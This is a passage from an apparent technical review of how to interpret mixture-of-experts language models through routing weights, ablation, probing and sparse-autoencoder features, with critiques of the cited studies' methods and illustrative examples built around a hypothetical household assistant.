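It is fairly clear that a higher average routing weight was almost no guide to which of the active experts mattered more on a token.

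The other statistics are harder to dismiss. Engmann and colleagues say the mixed signs look like chance, but 44 of the 60 effects are positive. The tests aren't independent, so this doesn't prove a real relation, but output size in particular may be a weak predictor. The test could easily have missed a weak predictor, because with 200 positions, a true d of 0.2 would pass the corrected threshold only about four times in ten.

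The exception is also less secure than it looks, because its Wilcoxon p-value is 0.019 and the corrected threshold for this set of tests is 0.01. Engmann and colleagues dismissed a similar effect of 0.222 in Qwen's last layer because its Wilcoxon result was too weak, and the same rule would exclude the exception. They still use the exception as evidence that their test could detect a real effect. It does fit the separate finding that higher-ranked experts helped more in OLMoE's last layer.

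In another experiment on OLMoE, they removed the highest-weighted active experts one after another, at 500 token positions in each of six layers. Removing seven of the eight raised the average error by at most 0.083 nats in the five earlier layers and by 0.431 in the last, where removing just one raised it by 0.082. The last layer as a whole mattered little on most tokens and a great deal on a few. After seven removals there, the median increase was below 0.02 nats, but the worst 5% of positions had increases of at least 2.63.

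This may explain why pruning works with so many different statistics. If nearly any expert in an early layer is safe to remove, it hardly matters which statistic ranks them. But each removal affected only one layer. Damage to several layers at once can be much worse, as Riquelme and colleagues found when they randomised the routers of an image classifier.

Engmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They removed one expert at one position, whereas pruning removes experts everywhere and is usually followed by retraining. They don't claim the effects are exactly zero, because their confidence intervals extend about 0.14 to each side. All three models have many experts per layer, and the result may not hold for models with few, such as Mixtral. Three models are also too few to show why OLMoE's last layer is different. The size of the contributions doesn't fully explain the difference,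 because it grew about as much with depth in Qwen without a comparable effect.

How often an expert runs could still predict how much deleting it would raise the total error. If two experts each lower the error by 0.01 nats when they run, and the first runs on 30% of tokens and the second on 3%, deleting the first raises the total error ten times as much. The audit would show no difference between them on a token that uses both.

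### Influential and dormant experts

Other studies have tried to identify directly which experts matter. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domain experts, which the router favours in a particular subject, from driver experts, which strongly influence the output. The study covers Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on emotion recognition, general knowledge and mathematics.

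Their score for domain experts multiplies how often an expert runs by a measure of certainty, which is 1 minus the average of −p log p, where p is the expert's weight among the selected experts. This measure is a poor indicator of the weight's size. An expert that always runs with a weight of 0.02 scores 0.92, and one that always runs with a weight of 0.9 scores 0.91. The score depends mostly on how often the expert runs.

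The test for driver experts changes an expert's routing score by one unit before the softmax and measures how much the model's output probabilities shift. This measures sensitivity to a change in routing, not the effect of removing the expert. How much the expert's weight changes depends on its original value. Raising the score by 1 takes a weight of 0.5 to 0.73, but a weight of 0.02 only to 0.05. Experts with substantial weights may therefore qualify as drivers partly because the test changes their weights more.

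Domain experts and driver experts can overlap, and both affected performance. When Hu, Li and colleagues reduced the routing scores of domain experts on emotion recognition, DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 55.6%. Reducing those of driver experts lowered it to 51.5%. In Mixtral, the domain experts had the larger effect. Accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.1% when their scores were reduced, and to 44.1% for driver experts. So an expert that the router selects often may matter as much as one that the sensitivity test identifies.

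In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that matter despite low weights. They tested each expert on tokens that were hard for the model to predict and on which that expert already ran. They removed the expert, shared its weight among the others in proportion to their own weights, and measured how much the prediction error rose. In layer 22 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, many experts had low routing weights, yet removing them raised the error by a large amount on average, while removing some other experts lowered it.

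This is good evidence that a low weight doesn't make an expert unimportant. But the term "dormant" implies that the experts would also help on tokens where the router doesn't select them. The removal test can't show this, because it only covers tokens on which they ran. A hard token may also be an unusual name or an arbitrary choice of word rather than a rare fact.

They tested the further claim by changing the routing. Experts with large measured effects got a bonus to their selection scores, and layers that seemed important for hard tokens got more active experts, while the total number of active experts stayed the same. Average scores on tests of factual accuracy rose from 48.0 to 50.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 38.1 to 43.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 33.6 to 35.5 in GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3, the bonus alone accounted for 1.3 points of the 1.9-point gain. On grade-school mathematics, the other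 two models' scores fell by 2.5 and 1.6 points.

The router's choices can evidently be improved for some purposes. It is less clear that the bonus only "tips the scale" when the router is uncertain. The bonus can be as large as 0.1, while the average softmax weight among 128 experts is 0.008, so it could often override the router. The bonus is also the same for every token, so the gains may come from using generally influential experts more often rather than from finding the right specialist for a particular fact.

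### What routing weights describe

Routing weights record exactly how the system combined its modules on each token. With top-k selection, a routed module that the router left out can't have affected that layer's output for that token, although it may have affected the final answer through other tokens. A weight of zero can therefore support a firmer conclusion than a high weight.

Over many tokens, the weights show how the work is spread over the modules, which engineers need to know when they distribute a model among machines. They also show which kinds of input go to which modules, and whether this changes between versions of a model. The weights and the sizes of the outputs together give each module's contribution to the sum. Researchers can use the weights to choose which modules to test first, but if they test only the highest-weighted ones, they may miss a module that matters on a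 few difficult inputs.

A chart in which the memory module averages 0.5 over a thousand questions supports the claim that the router gave memory half the weight on those questions, but not that the assistant got half its answers from memory.

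## What removing a module can show

Ablating a module can show how it affects the household assistant's behaviour, which a chart of weights can't. But there are several ways to switch a module off, and they can give different results for the same module.

### The choices behind an ablation

An ablation takes five steps:

1. Choose the module to remove.
2. Choose a replacement for its output, such as zeros, its average output over many questions, or its output on another question.
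3. Choose a rule for its routing weight. The replacement can keep the weight, the other modules can share it, or the router can pick another module.
4. Choose the tasks, including some that shouldn't need the module.
5. Remove a control module with a similar weight and output size in the same way, and compare the damage.

What an ablation removes depends on what replaces the module's output. Suppose the memory module returns (5, 1), (5, 2) and (5, 3) on three questions, where the first number never changes and the second identifies a shelf. Replacing the output with zeros removes both numbers. Replacing it with the average, (5, 2), keeps the constant and removes only the differences between questions. Using the output from another question supplies the wrong shelf. If the rest of the assistant relies on the constant 5, zeros may spoil every answer, even those that do not depend on the shelf.

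How the engineer sets the remaining weights after removing a module matters just as much. Suppose two modules have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and return the same vector v, so their weighted sum is 0.7v + 0.3v = v. If the engineer removes the first module and rescales the remaining weight to 1, the sum is still v and no answer changes. If the engineer leaves the remaining weight at 0.3, the sum shrinks to 0.3v and the answers may get worse. Unchanged answers show that the second module can replace the first, not that the first was unused, since it supplied 70% of the sum in the intact system. Worse answers might only show that the rest of the system needs a vector of the usual length.

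Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tested single experts in OLMoE by setting their outputs to zero, leaving the router and other experts unchanged. They acknowledge that the damage may look local partly because of the routing, as it would if three identical modules sat behind a selective router.

The control is necessary because removing almost anything does some harm. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) used two controls when testing experts that seemed to hold the answer to a particular question. Removing the same number of random experts had a noticeable effect, and removing experts selected for other questions had an only slightly larger one. Removing the experts selected for that question did considerably more damage, which is good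 evidence that the method found something specific to that question.

### Activity outside the normal range

Replacing an output with zeros can also put the network in a state that it never met in training. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for measuring how far an ablation departs from normal activity. They used pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. If a neuron's activity is a on the true statement and a′ on the false one, setting it to v gives a dose of

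λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was on the true statement, −1 gives it the value from the false statement, and 0 removes the difference between them.

Suppose the activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2(3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3. This pushes the neuron three times as far from the midpoint, in the "false" direction, as a real false statement does, rather than erasing its signal. Substituting an average output, or the output from another input, also applies a dose that the researcher usually hasn't measured.

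In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, later parts of the network responded roughly linearly to doses between 1 and −1, but the response levelled off beyond −1. A removal that falls far outside the normal range is therefore a poor guide to what the module contributes within that range.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used the effects of brain damage to infer how the mind is organised. A single dissociation is damage that harms one task much more than another. A double dissociation is a pair of lesions, one mainly harming the first task and the other the second. The table gives invented examples for the assistant, shown as percentage-point drops in accuracy.

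| Damage | Questions about the past | Questions about a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Memory module removed | 40 | 3 |
| Perception module removed | 2 | 55 |
| One shared module, lightly damaged | 5 | 35 |
| One shared module, heavily damaged | 70 | 45 |

The row for the memory module is a single dissociation, which by itself might only mean that questions about the past are easier to disrupt. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained simple networks on items that followed a rule and items that didn't, then removed random connections. The networks lost the irregular items before regular ones of the same frequency, although no part of the network was reserved for either kind. This is another reason to have a control module, because if removing it produces the same pattern, the pattern comes from the tasks.

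Removing the perception module has the opposite effect, so fragility can't explain both results. But the last two rows also look like a double dissociation, even though they come from damage to a single module. Light damage mainly harms questions about photographs, and heavy damage mainly harms questions about the past. This is a resource artefact, which can arise when two tasks depend on the same resource in different ways. It can be identified by comparing the rows within each column, since heavy damage is worse than light damage for both tasks. In the memory and perception rows, which removal is worse depends on the task.

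### Plaut's reading network

Psychologists often took a double dissociation as evidence for separate modules. For example, one patient with a reading disorder, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. A natural explanation would be that the brain has one module for each kind of word.

*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reproduced the pattern in a neural network that had no such modules. The network, from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993), converts letters to meanings and meanings to sounds. Extra "clean-up" units help correct small errors in its first attempt. It learned 40 words, and the concrete words had more active features of meaning than the abstract ones.

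Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both parts of the network. As Bullinaria explains, the richer patterns of concrete words made more use of the clean-up units, and abstract words depended more on the direct connections.

This refutes the inference from a double dissociation to a separate module for each task, but not the weaker claim that the two damaged parts do different work, which was true of Plaut's network. Bullinaria therefore sees the dispute as largely about the word "module". The psychologist Nick Chater argues that double dissociation fails as a general rule of inference, but that lesions can still rule out theories that can't reproduce their effects.

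Unlike Plaut's network, the assistant has separate modules, but the same caution applies to their functions. Even if removing memory mainly harms answers to questions about the past, and removing perception mainly harms answers to questions about photographs, both modules may take part in answering both kinds of question.

Plaut also warned against relying on single cases, because equally large lesions could have different effects. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, report that random damage to either pathway in Plaut's model could produce either deficit. They then trained ten versions of a simpler network, which maps sounds directly to meanings, on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, and removed random connections from copies of each version. Damage to the connections between sound and meaning produced both kinds of deficit at every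 level of damage from 10% to 80%, while damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only concrete deficits. Someone who picked two damaged copies with opposite deficits could report a double dissociation even though the same set of connections was damaged in both. Averages over many lesions would be better evidence for a difference between parts.

### The same function learned twice

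Two parts of a network can also show a nearly perfect double dissociation while computing the same function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* using learned masks, which identify the connection weights (ordinary parameters, not routing weights) that a network needs for a task.

The researchers trained a network and froze it, then gave each connection a learned probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9. They trained these probabilities on one task, rewarding correct answers and penalising kept connections, so connections the task didn't need tended to drop out. The final mask kept every connection with a probability above one half. Inverting the mask removes those connections and keeps the rest, which tests whether the network can still perform another task without them.

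In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. It could in principle have used one adder for both sums. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary feed-forward network on each sum. Guessing would score about 1%.

| Connections kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask trained on a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 20% | 94% |
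| Mask trained on c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except that mask | 92% | 21% |

Removing the connections for either sum left the network's ability to compute the other mostly intact. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate places. These parts don't meet the definition of functional specialisation because they both do addition, even though the network depends on each for its own inputs. Researchers can't detect this duplication with a removal test unless they also run both parts on the same numbers.

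Csordás and colleagues found that addition and multiplication used partly separate weights when the two operations had the same inputs and outputs, especially in the hidden layers. Across their experiments, whether operations shared weights depended more on the location of their inputs and outputs than on how similar the operations were. They suggest that ordinary networks struggle to send different data to a common part because the same connections have to both route and transform the data. A router might help, as in Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's system, which reused a single incrementer for repeated additions.

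These results from small networks are now mainly of historical interest, but the choice of measure still matters. Csordás and colleagues based most of their conclusions on performance under a mask rather than on how far two masks overlap. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the parts of language models that handle grammar with those that handle other uses of language. The two sets of parts separated only when measured by how well the parts for one task perform another.

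### Compensation by the rest of the network

Removing a module also changes the input to later layers, and their response to it can hide the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

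The best-known example is in GPT-2-small, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure this preference as the difference between the two names' scores, which is 2.57. Three attention heads, small parallel parts of the attention layers, help produce the preference. Removing all three changes the difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

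A dormant backup therefore looks irrelevant as long as the main part works. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues first remove the main heads and then test which other heads become more important. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such parts switch on at all. In their account, many are counterweights, which partly oppose a signal all the time and stop doing so when it disappears. They describe a part's contribution to the right answer as

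E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is its contribution at a dose of 0 and a negative γ marks a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the part contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. A simple on-off test would make this look like a rescue. Of 81 later parts that they tested in the four models, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2-small's circuit for the names, seven of the ten heads that they could test fitted the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

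The straight-line response is fairly persuasive, since a part that switched on at a threshold would produce a bend. But the backups still matter, because they support the answer after the removal. Several mechanisms may also be involved. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model recovered 0.97 points of the lost score, of which 0.51 came from increased contributions by other heads and layers. In another model, compensation also occurred when the targeted heads stayed active at a lower numerical precision, so it isn't just a side effect of replacing outputs with zeros.

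Most of this evidence concerns attention heads, but the problem applies to modules too. Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so zeroing one expert's output doesn't affect the others in that layer on that token. It can affect later layers, whose routers may choose different experts. Experts within a layer can also be redundant. Engmann and colleagues found that removing most of a token's active experts in OLMoE's earlier layers did little harm.

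Retraining changes the result again. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a single-word reading network, and retraining it turned small differences between kinds of word into a strong dissociation. A test on a pruned and retrained model therefore partly measures how the model adapted to the pruning.

### Removing single experts in a small language model

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports some of the clearest effects of removing individual experts. The experiments used the same models, of about 80 million parameters, as Ternovtsii and Bilak's comparison of routers. Each expert measures the hidden state along one direction and adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so it has much less room for several functions than an expert in a large model. Even so, when the words that each expert favours were inspected by hand, only about 15% of the experts were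 classed as clear specialists and 65% as moderately mixed.

For each prompt, the researchers found the expert with the highest weight in a layer and set it to zero. On "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. The model clearly relied on this expert here, but this is one word in one prompt, and the expert was chosen because it had the highest weight. Of the knockouts the paper lists, this one also changed the model's predictions the most. Its KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, was 0.468, compared with an average of 0.162 for layer 6.

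In a separate test, the researchers blocked an expert from selection, so the router could pick a replacement. They chose experts for four categories of words and measured how much less probable those words became on suitable prompts.

| Expert's category | Change after blocking it | Change after blocking a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Geography | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
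| Discourse, such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

The effects of removing the time and geography experts are stronger evidence than the "brain" example, because they persisted when the router could use another expert. Also blocking up to 99 of the time expert's neighbours made almost no difference, which suggests that those neighbours had not been compensating. The experts for numbers and discourse rarely ran on the test prompts, so finding no effect when they were removed doesn't show that they have no function.

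The random control is weak because at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on a token, so a random expert would usually have been inactive. Another active expert with a similar weight would have been a better comparison. The paper also cautions that its results may not extend to models with billions of parameters or to larger experts.

### Conclusions from a drop in performance

| Result | What follows | What remains open |
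|---|---|---|
| Selective drop | Under this removal rule, the system depends on the module more for one task than for the others | Whether the module performs the task itself, and whether another module could do the same work |
| General drop | The removal disrupts something that many tasks need | Whether the module has a specific function as well, or the replacement caused the damage |
| No drop | The system can do these tasks without the module under this rule | Whether it uses the module when intact, and whether other tasks need it |

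If removing a module lowers performance on only some tasks, an engineer can let the router choose a replacement and run the other modules on the same inputs. If the assistant still fails at questions about the past and no other module returns last week's titles, the case for a specialised memory module is much stronger. The choice of what to remove also matters. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to decide which parts to remove and found that the effects depended on the classifier's training data.

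A general drop in performance is more informative if the researcher also looks at the errors. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damage to feed-forward networks tended to make the output vague, formulaic or unrelated to the prompt, whereas damage to attention produced a different pattern of symptoms. An overall accuracy score could miss this difference. Repeating the test with the module's output replaced by its average instead of zeros can show whether the zeros caused most of the damage.

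When removing a module changes nothing, the next step is to remove its likely substitutes as well. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* reports that removing experts was much less effective for questions the model could answer in more than 80% of the languages tested. This may be because the model stores such knowledge more robustly. If so, ablation may be least likely to find the modules behind the questions a model answers most reliably.

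## What can be read from a module's activity

Ablation can show what the household assistant loses without its memory module, but not what information the module's output contains while it runs. To find that information, researchers train probes on the module's activity. Probes take little compute and give a clear number, but it's easy to read too much into it.

### How a probe works

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the memory module's output contains the fact that *Dracula* was on last week's shelf. The test takes four steps:

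1. Run the assistant on 1,000 questions about different shelves, and save the vector a that the memory module returns for each.
2. Label each vector "yes" or "no", depending on whether *Dracula* was on that shelf.
3. Train a classifier on 750 of the vectors. A common choice is logistic regression, which learns a vector w and a constant b and gives the probability of "yes" as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))).
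4. Measure its accuracy on the other 250.

If *Dracula* was on 70% of the shelves, a classifier that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time, so an accuracy of 72% would mean very little. An accuracy of 95% would show that the module's output contains the information. It wouldn't show that the module added it, because the question itself might mention the book, or that the assistant uses it, because later parts of the system may ignore it.

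### Why the module's input reveals little

All the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer receive the same hidden state, x. For any given set of tokens, a probe on x therefore has the same accuracy for every expert and can't distinguish between them.

Even a module's output can mostly reflect its input, so a probe can succeed on that output when the module has learned nothing. Suppose an untrained module multiplies its input x by a random invertible matrix A. If a probe with weights w can find the title in x, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw can find it equally well in Ax, because both probes give the same number for every input.

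A module that depends only on x can't add information about last week's shelf that x lacks, but it can make information already in x easier for a simple probe or a later layer to extract. A memory module with its own records, however, can return titles that appear nowhere in x.

*MoE Lens* illustrates how the shared input can dominate a comparison. The paper compared two hidden states in DeepSeekMoE, one after adding only the top-weighted expert's output and the other after adding the outputs of all six active experts. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, reached 0.95 in some layers. But both vectors include the hidden state from before the experts ran. If that state is (10, 0, 0), the top expert adds (0, 2, 0), and the six together add (0, 0, 2), the similarity is 100/104, or 0.96, although the similarity between the two additions is 0. The paper's better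 evidence is that perplexity rose by only 5% when the model used a single expert.

A more informative test probes only what the module writes, and compares the accuracy with several baselines.

| Baseline | What an equally high accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Other modules, on the same inputs | The information isn't particular to this module |
| An untrained copy of the module | The module may only be passing on its input |
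| The same activity with shuffled labels | The probe's success has nothing to do with the property |

The untrained copy matters in practice, as Béna and Goodman found when they could read digits from a network with random recurrent weights.

Probing other modules can overturn a conclusion drawn from one. *Output Dilution* (2026) trained a probe for moral content on each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, at 11 points during the model's training. At the earliest point, after about 0.4% of training, mean accuracy in the best layer was already 92.1%, and 1,006 of the 1,024 probes exceeded 75%. Someone who had probed only one expert could easily have concluded that it specialised in moral content.

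The paper also reports the Gini coefficient of the accuracies, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all are equal. It stayed between 0.012 and 0.018 in the best layer. A coefficient this low does not by itself show that most experts are accurate. If chance is 50%, a layer with one perfect expert and 63 at chance would have a coefficient of 0.015. But that layer would average only 51%, so the high average rules this case out. Moral content therefore seems to be readable almost everywhere in OLMoE, although the experts could still use it differently.

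### What the probe itself can learn

A powerful probe can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that memorises that "walk" is a verb. Its accuracy would be high even if the activity contained nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on these labels and computes

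selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This selectivity is a property of the probe and is unrelated to routing selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found that, on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with the measure. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activity can't encode random labels. If "walk" always has the same random label, activity that clearly identifies the word also determines the label, so a high control score isn't necessarily caused by the probe.

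A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run of the model. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore used a control that shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

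The labels in that experiment record the results of interventions, so the probes are more relevant to causal questions than most. But the probes still only predict which states will work. To find out whether the feature a probe detects is what makes a state work, someone would have to change only that feature.

### Whether the system uses the information

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, provide an unusually clean example of information that is present but unused. They split each hidden state into a part that the router can detect and a part that it can't:

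h = h_visible + h_blind

The blind part of a token is the part that the router's table maps to zero. For the router with rows (3, 0, 0) for memory and (0, 3, 0) for perception, a token at (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) has visible part (1.0, 0.2, 0) and blind part (0, 0, 0.5).

In six mixture-of-experts models, probes on the visible part predicted the layer's top-ranked expert about 99% of the time. Probes on the blind part were right about 67% of the time, although that part can't influence the choice. With dozens of alternatives, a 67% success rate would normally look like strong evidence of a connection. The two parts presumably vary together, since tokens of the same kind resemble each other in both.

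Ye and colleagues overstate a related result. A probe given only the 2% of hidden-state coordinates with the largest values predicted the top expert with 31% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model and layer, and they call these coordinates "causally sufficient". A causal test would set the other 98% to a neutral value and check whether the router still makes the same choice.

To test use more generally, a researcher can remove the property and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced a method of this kind under the name amnesic probing. For a single probe direction w, the removal is

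a′ = a − [(w·a)/(w·w)] w

If a is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then a′ is (0, 4), and the probe can no longer distinguish this activity from any other. If the assistant still reports that *Dracula* was on the shelf, it didn't need that direction to do so, though it may have another copy of the fact. If it no longer reports the book, the engineer should also remove a random direction as a control. The direction might also encode more than the book's presence. For example, if *Dracula* appeared only on shelves of horror novels, removing the direction may also remove information about horror.

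### Features that predict routing

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which Zhuo and colleagues used on the output of a layer, learn their features from the activity itself. For a hidden state x, the approximation is

x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is its strength, and all but a few of the strengths are zero. Researchers, or more often a language model, then describe each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

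*RouterInterp* uses such features to describe why tokens go to particular experts. Its autoencoders for OLMoE have 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. For each expert, it estimates how much every feature contributes to the expert's margin, which is its score minus the threshold for selection. If an expert scores 2.0 against a threshold of 1.5 and one feature contributes 0.8, removing that feature would lower the margin from 0.5 to −0.3, and the expert would not run. The features that best distinguish an expert are those that contribute more on tokens it receives than on tokens it doesn't.

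The paper uses these features to compare two hypotheses. Under domain specialisation, the features that send tokens to an expert are closely related, such as those for anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under superposed specialisation, they form several unrelated groups. A language model described each expert's top 20 features, and an algorithm sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's score is the number of clusters its 20 features fall into.

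Twenty features occupied an average of 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. If they were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, they would occupy about 16.6. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

These results make it unlikely that most experts cover a single subject. But the paper assumes that a domain specialist's features would all fall into exactly one cluster, which is very strict, because medical topics such as anatomy and diseases might well fall into different clusters. The features are also more closely related than random ones: their cluster count is about a third of the way from the 16.6 expected for random features to the predicted 1. If the clusters are unequal in size, the random count should be lower than 16.6 and the difference smaller.

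*RouterInterp* offers two explanations for unrelated features sharing an expert. Preprocessor directives and spices rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Load balancing over small batches may also contribute, through the flattening effect that Qiu and colleagues measured. If this effect matters much, experts should occupy fewer clusters in models that balance over more varied text.

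Routing also depends on many features at once. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, probes on the autoencoder's features predicted which experts would run with an F1 score of 0.730, compared with 0.296 for a table of the experts each token usually goes to. With only the strongest feature on each token, the score dropped to 0.185. This result alone doesn't favour either hypothesis, since many features can belong to one subject. The method depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden states worst, probes on the most active coordinates did better than probes on its features.

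*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to define a Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how far experts specialise by meaning. The index did not simply rise during training, and it did not keep increasing as models improved. The paper suggests an optimal level of specialisation exists. This is possible, but establishing it would require training otherwise similar models to different levels of specialisation and comparing their performance.

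### One label for each expert

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee conclude, more optimistically, that a short description can usually capture what an expert does. Their first argument is based on how many neurons are needed to detect a concept. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages, they found the k neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a probe to detect the concept from those neurons alone. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, while ordinary models usually needed more. The gap was wider for models that run a smaller fraction of their experts.

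Part of the gap may come from the test. The probes used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, and each model's result came from its best expert and layer. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95, unless the researchers rebalance the data after this filtering. A neuron might also respond to both LaTeX brackets and French verbs but look dedicated to brackets because its expert never receives French. The result would still fairly describe what the neuron does in the model, but the router would be partly responsible for it.

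They then labelled whole experts. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages in which the expert's weighted output was largest at some token, along with the words that this output promoted, and wrote one sentence about the expert's role. A second model read 20 new passages, half of which had activated the expert, and used the sentence to decide which ones had. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and they were often very narrow. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to Iranian administrative geography, and one in OLMoE completed the rules of role-playing games.

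*RouterInterp* tested this labelling method on a harder task, in which the label was used to predict when the router would select the expert and only 15% of the passages were positive.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Label from the expert's largest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
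| Label from autoencoder features | 0.492 | 0.602 |

On the original, balanced test, a baseline that always predicts the expert will run would score 0.67, so the earlier score of 0.8 is less impressive than it seems. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels based on the largest outputs were so narrow that they scored zero. However, the new test favours *RouterInterp* because it measures how well labels predict selection, while Herbst and colleagues wanted to describe what experts contribute.

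The paper also tests the labels with 600 sentences written to suit 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the second "the" and promote "room" as the next word. In most cases, the chosen expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The paper calls this test causal attribution, although the test calculates contributions without altering the model.

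### Meaning in the path through the layers

Ye and colleagues looked for meaning in the sequence of experts a token passes through. They recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings but quite different spellings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another the brand names Adidas, Lenovo (in Chinese) and McDonald.

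The same token can also take different paths depending on context. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed visibly different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports a similar result for "bank" in a small model, where the experts for "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" overlapped by 14.3% at the first routing step.

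With 32 experts in each of nine layers, a token can take about 35 trillion possible paths. Tokens share a path only if they go to the same expert in every layer, so they should be somewhat similar under any router that treats similar hidden states alike. Paths through the same model with random routing tables would be a useful baseline.

Ye and colleagues sorted the visible parts, the blind parts and the full hidden states into 32 clusters per layer, then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in each case. Ten tokens from a group included, on average, 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the full state. The visible part therefore seems to group words by role or meaning rather than by spelling. However, it has at most 32 dimensions in this model, while the blind part has at least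 2,848, and an arbitrary 32-dimensional slice might also lose some of the detail that identifies a word. These figures come from the clusters, so they don't directly measure the paths tokens take through the experts.

### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the units are clear.

| Work | What it describes | Finding |
|---|---|---|
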